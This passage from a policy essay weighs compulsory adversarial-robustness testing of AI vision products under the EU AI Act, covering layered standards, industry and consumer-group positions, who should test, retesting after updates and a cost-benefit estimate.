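The right measure also depends on which mistakes matter. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos for children, which should reject some harmless videos if that keeps out harmful ones. A shop may accept false alarms so that it misses fewer shoplifters. A single minimum accuracy for both systems would not reflect which mistakes matter more in each case.

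Benchmarks can also become obsolete within months, while standards take much longer to change, Tamponi and colleagues warn. Once a company must pass a test to sell its product, it has a strong reason to design for that test. *Turning Lemons into Peaches* mentions reports that Fiat designed diesel engines whose emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, slightly longer than the official test of the time. A vision developer could get a similar result without cheating, by training on the stickers from last year's official test, unless the testers keep changing them.

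A certificate might also give buyers false confidence, which is the main worry of Cullen and colleagues. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect companies to treat the legal minimum as the goal. Supporters of testing can reply that buyers now rely on advertising, so even limited information would be an improvement. But that is true only if the information is relevant, and a certificate based on the pixel test would steer a carmaker towards Camera A.

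### A layered standard that people can update

Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in several layers, with a shared collection of tests that changes faster than the standards do. Applied to the exam camera, their proposal would work like this:

1. A horizontal standard, meaning one for all kinds of AI, defines common principles, terms and minimum evidence. The company has to state which result must stay stable, such as the share of phones detected, and which changes the camera must withstand.
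2. A domain standard turns the legal duty into measurable criteria for that field. It identifies risks at each stage, from collecting training pictures to using the camera in a classroom.
3. A taxonomy lists possible disturbances according to the use, the data and the type of model, together with their causes and remedies. For this camera it might include patterned stickers, unusual phone cases and poor light.
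4. An online repository links each risk to recommended tests and describes their limits. The European standards organisations maintain it, and companies can propose new methods and report their experience.
5. The repository also points to suitable benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products in nearly real conditions under an authority's supervision.

If students invented a new adversarial sticker, somebody could add a test for it to the repository without waiting for a new edition of the standard. The proposal therefore deals well with tests becoming outdated and with differences between uses.

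It departs from the approach of the Commission's research centre, which prefers a few requirements that apply across sectors, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. The centre also expects those requirements to be clear enough for particular uses, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues call hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request to the standards organisations supports their view, since it calls for at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them.

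The proposal does less to stop developers from choosing easy tests. Companies' contributions to the repository would be informative, but providers would still select the methods that suit their product. A company could contribute a test its own camera passes, then cite the repository as support for using it. Somebody also has to keep the repository current. Tamponi and colleagues mention an OECD catalogue of AI tools and metrics that is already out of date.

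A regulator could solve part of this by publishing an annual edition with a few compulsory tests for each use. A camera sold in 2028 would have to pass the 2028 edition, and newer tests would stay optional until 2029. Companies would need notice, though. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry's European association, says firms typically need at least 12 months to adopt a standard after the Commission cites it.

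### Industry, consumer groups and testers disagree about the rules

DIGITALEUROPE proposes putting the AI requirements for regulated products into the laws for each sector, so that machinery or medical device authorities could apply them in their own way. Nine organisations opposed this in an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* ("No fragmentation of EU AI regulation", March 2026). They argued that most product laws contain no specific AI requirements, and that even the rules for medical devices and machinery leave out robustness. The signatories included AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, but also TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, and DEKRA, a testing company, both of which would gain from more testing.

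The consumer organisation BEUC took the same side in *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026), which calls sector laws ill-equipped for AI risks and warns of gaps for toys and medical devices. Firms interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) also valued common standards and a level playing field.

This dispute is about where to put the requirements. Neither DIGITALEUROPE nor the open letter proposes a particular attack test for cameras. Tamponi and colleagues suggest domain standards under a common law, which could partly satisfy both sides because an industry would get its own tests while staying within the general framework.

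*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that several members of the committee drafting the AI standards warned that smaller drafting groups and shorter procedures could undermine consensus. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, also says that speed must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality. These concerns matter more if a standard contains a compulsory pass mark, because whoever sets the mark decides which products people can buy.

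CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced in June that the first of the new standards was complete. The standard covers quality management, the processes a company uses to control its work. An outside body can check those processes, but that check doesn't show whether a camera detects a phone with stickers on it.

### Who should run the test?

Developers can test most cheaply and most often, but they also want to sell the product. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for the AI Act's internal control procedure to stay "free from opt-outs".

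An accredited laboratory is more independent, but the developer usually pays it and may look for a lenient one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that industry can capture certifiers. They recommend public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. There may also be too few laboratories. DIGITALEUROPE says that bodies approved under existing product laws aren't necessarily equipped or willing to assess AI, and the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) reports delays in appointing assessment bodies.

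Laboratories also need enough access to the systems they test. DIGITALEUROPE wants to remove the authorities' power to demand source code, because disclosure could expose trade secrets and create security risks. The same argument could apply to a network's weights, though they are different from source code, and withholding them would rule out white-box tests.

A public body could run the test without a commercial interest in the result. It could buy products from ordinary sellers, as the US road safety agency does with cars, so the developer couldn't prepare a special sample. It would need public money or fees, and would have to recruit specialists who could earn more in industry.

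The developer could run every test, and a public body could repeat a random tenth of them. Nine out of ten false reports would escape this check, so if a false report were worth €200,000 to the developer, the penalty would have to exceed €2 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

EU law already recognises outside certificates. Nolte and colleagues point out that a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts towards the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the certificate covers them. Authorities could extend such a scheme to cover attacks on cameras without amending the AI Act, but companies would still be free to show compliance another way.

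### When should a developer repeat it?

Any change to the network or the camera can make a test result outdated. A product that hasn't changed can also become easier to fool when somebody publishes a new attack method.

Testing everything again after each update would be expensive and could make products less secure. If a laboratory test costs €50,000, a till maker might delay a small fix until it has several others to include. DIGITALEUROPE wants the law's term "substantial modification" to exclude limited changes and updates. That is reasonable for a new menu on the till's screen, but risky for an update to the neural network that changes few lines of code but millions of weights.

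A better rule would match the test to the change:

- After any change to the network, the developer runs a fixed automated suite and keeps the results.
- A new network, a new camera or a new use requires another independent test of the complete product.
- When a serious new attack appears, the developer has a set period, such as 60 days, to test against it.
- An urgent security repair can go out immediately, with the test to follow.

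The suite in the first step could miss a new weakness, and a long series of small updates could change a product completely, so the authority might also require a full test every two or three years.

### Do the benefits justify the cost?

Nobody has measured how much harm a compulsory vision test would prevent, so the fourth premise is the hardest to establish. A rough calculation shows what it would take. Suppose testing and the resulting repairs cost €200,000 per product, and the test prevents half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test pays for itself if the number of such attacks over the product's life exceeds

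€200,000 / (0.5 × harm per attack).

| Product | Assumed harm per successful attack | Attacks needed to justify the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit till | €2 | 200,000 |
| Bank's face check | €5,000 | 80 |
| Car's sign reader | €3 million for a fatal crash | 0.13, or about one crash for every 7.5 car models |

The number of units sold matters too. For a maker with 10,000 tills in use, 200,000 attacks are 20 per till, which is plausible over ten years. A maker with 100 tills would need 2,000 per till. A fixed testing fee therefore favours large companies. Tsoy's model predicts a similar problem with strict rules. A minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but if it is too strict, lower profits may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one supplier and one firm, weak rules could reduce safety, though Tsoy doesn't find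 this effect.

The calculation should include only attacks that cheaper measures wouldn't stop. If an attendant's spot checks would catch most mislabelled mangoes anyway, the test prevents far less than half of the loss. The table compares the test with the main alternatives.

| Measure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, such as a map or second sensor | Can stop attacks that nobody foresaw | Attackers look for places where the backup doesn't work |
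| Monitoring after sale | Can catch attacks invented after the test | Many successful attacks leave no trace |
| Liability | Makes the developer pay for harm to others | The victim has to show what caused the failure |
| Incident reporting | Lets other developers learn from an attack | Somebody has to recognise the attack first |
| Compulsory test | Finds faults before anyone suffers harm | Covers only the attacks in the test |

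Redundancy may be the best investment for some products, and a company would get credit for it if the test covered the complete system. Monitoring is harder to rely on, since customers may not want to share their data. DIGITALEUROPE asks that the AI Act recognise customers' right to restrict the collection of data and logs. Incident reporting works best where investigators examine every serious failure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that aviation and medicines have established reporting systems, while AI in the United States has no standardised compulsory channel.

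Liability is the strongest alternative to a compulsory test, because it makes the developer consider the cyclist without dictating which test to run. But it can also discourage testing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a risk the company documented but didn't fix can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. A carmaker's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody test the sign reader too closely. A compulsory test would remove that option, and its results could help a victim prove that the carmaker knew about the fault. The carmaker could also use a pass in its defence, so courts would have to treat a pass as evidence rather than as immunity from liability.

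No product clearly satisfies all four premises. Face checks best satisfy the first and third, because criminals already attack them and laboratories have a workable test, but many large buyers ask for that test without a law requiring it. Cars best satisfy the second, because other road users bear so much of the harm. However, the published sticker attacks on cars mostly failed, and there is no suitable test of the complete car yet. The exam camera falls between the two, since it has motivated attackers and small buyers but the harm is usually less serious.

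A regulator could start by requiring a test and a published score, without setting a pass mark. Buyers could then compare products, and the regulator would learn what scores are achievable before it banned anything. This would suit tills and exam cameras better than cars, because a carmaker could publish a poor score and keep selling the car, and other road users would still face the same risk.
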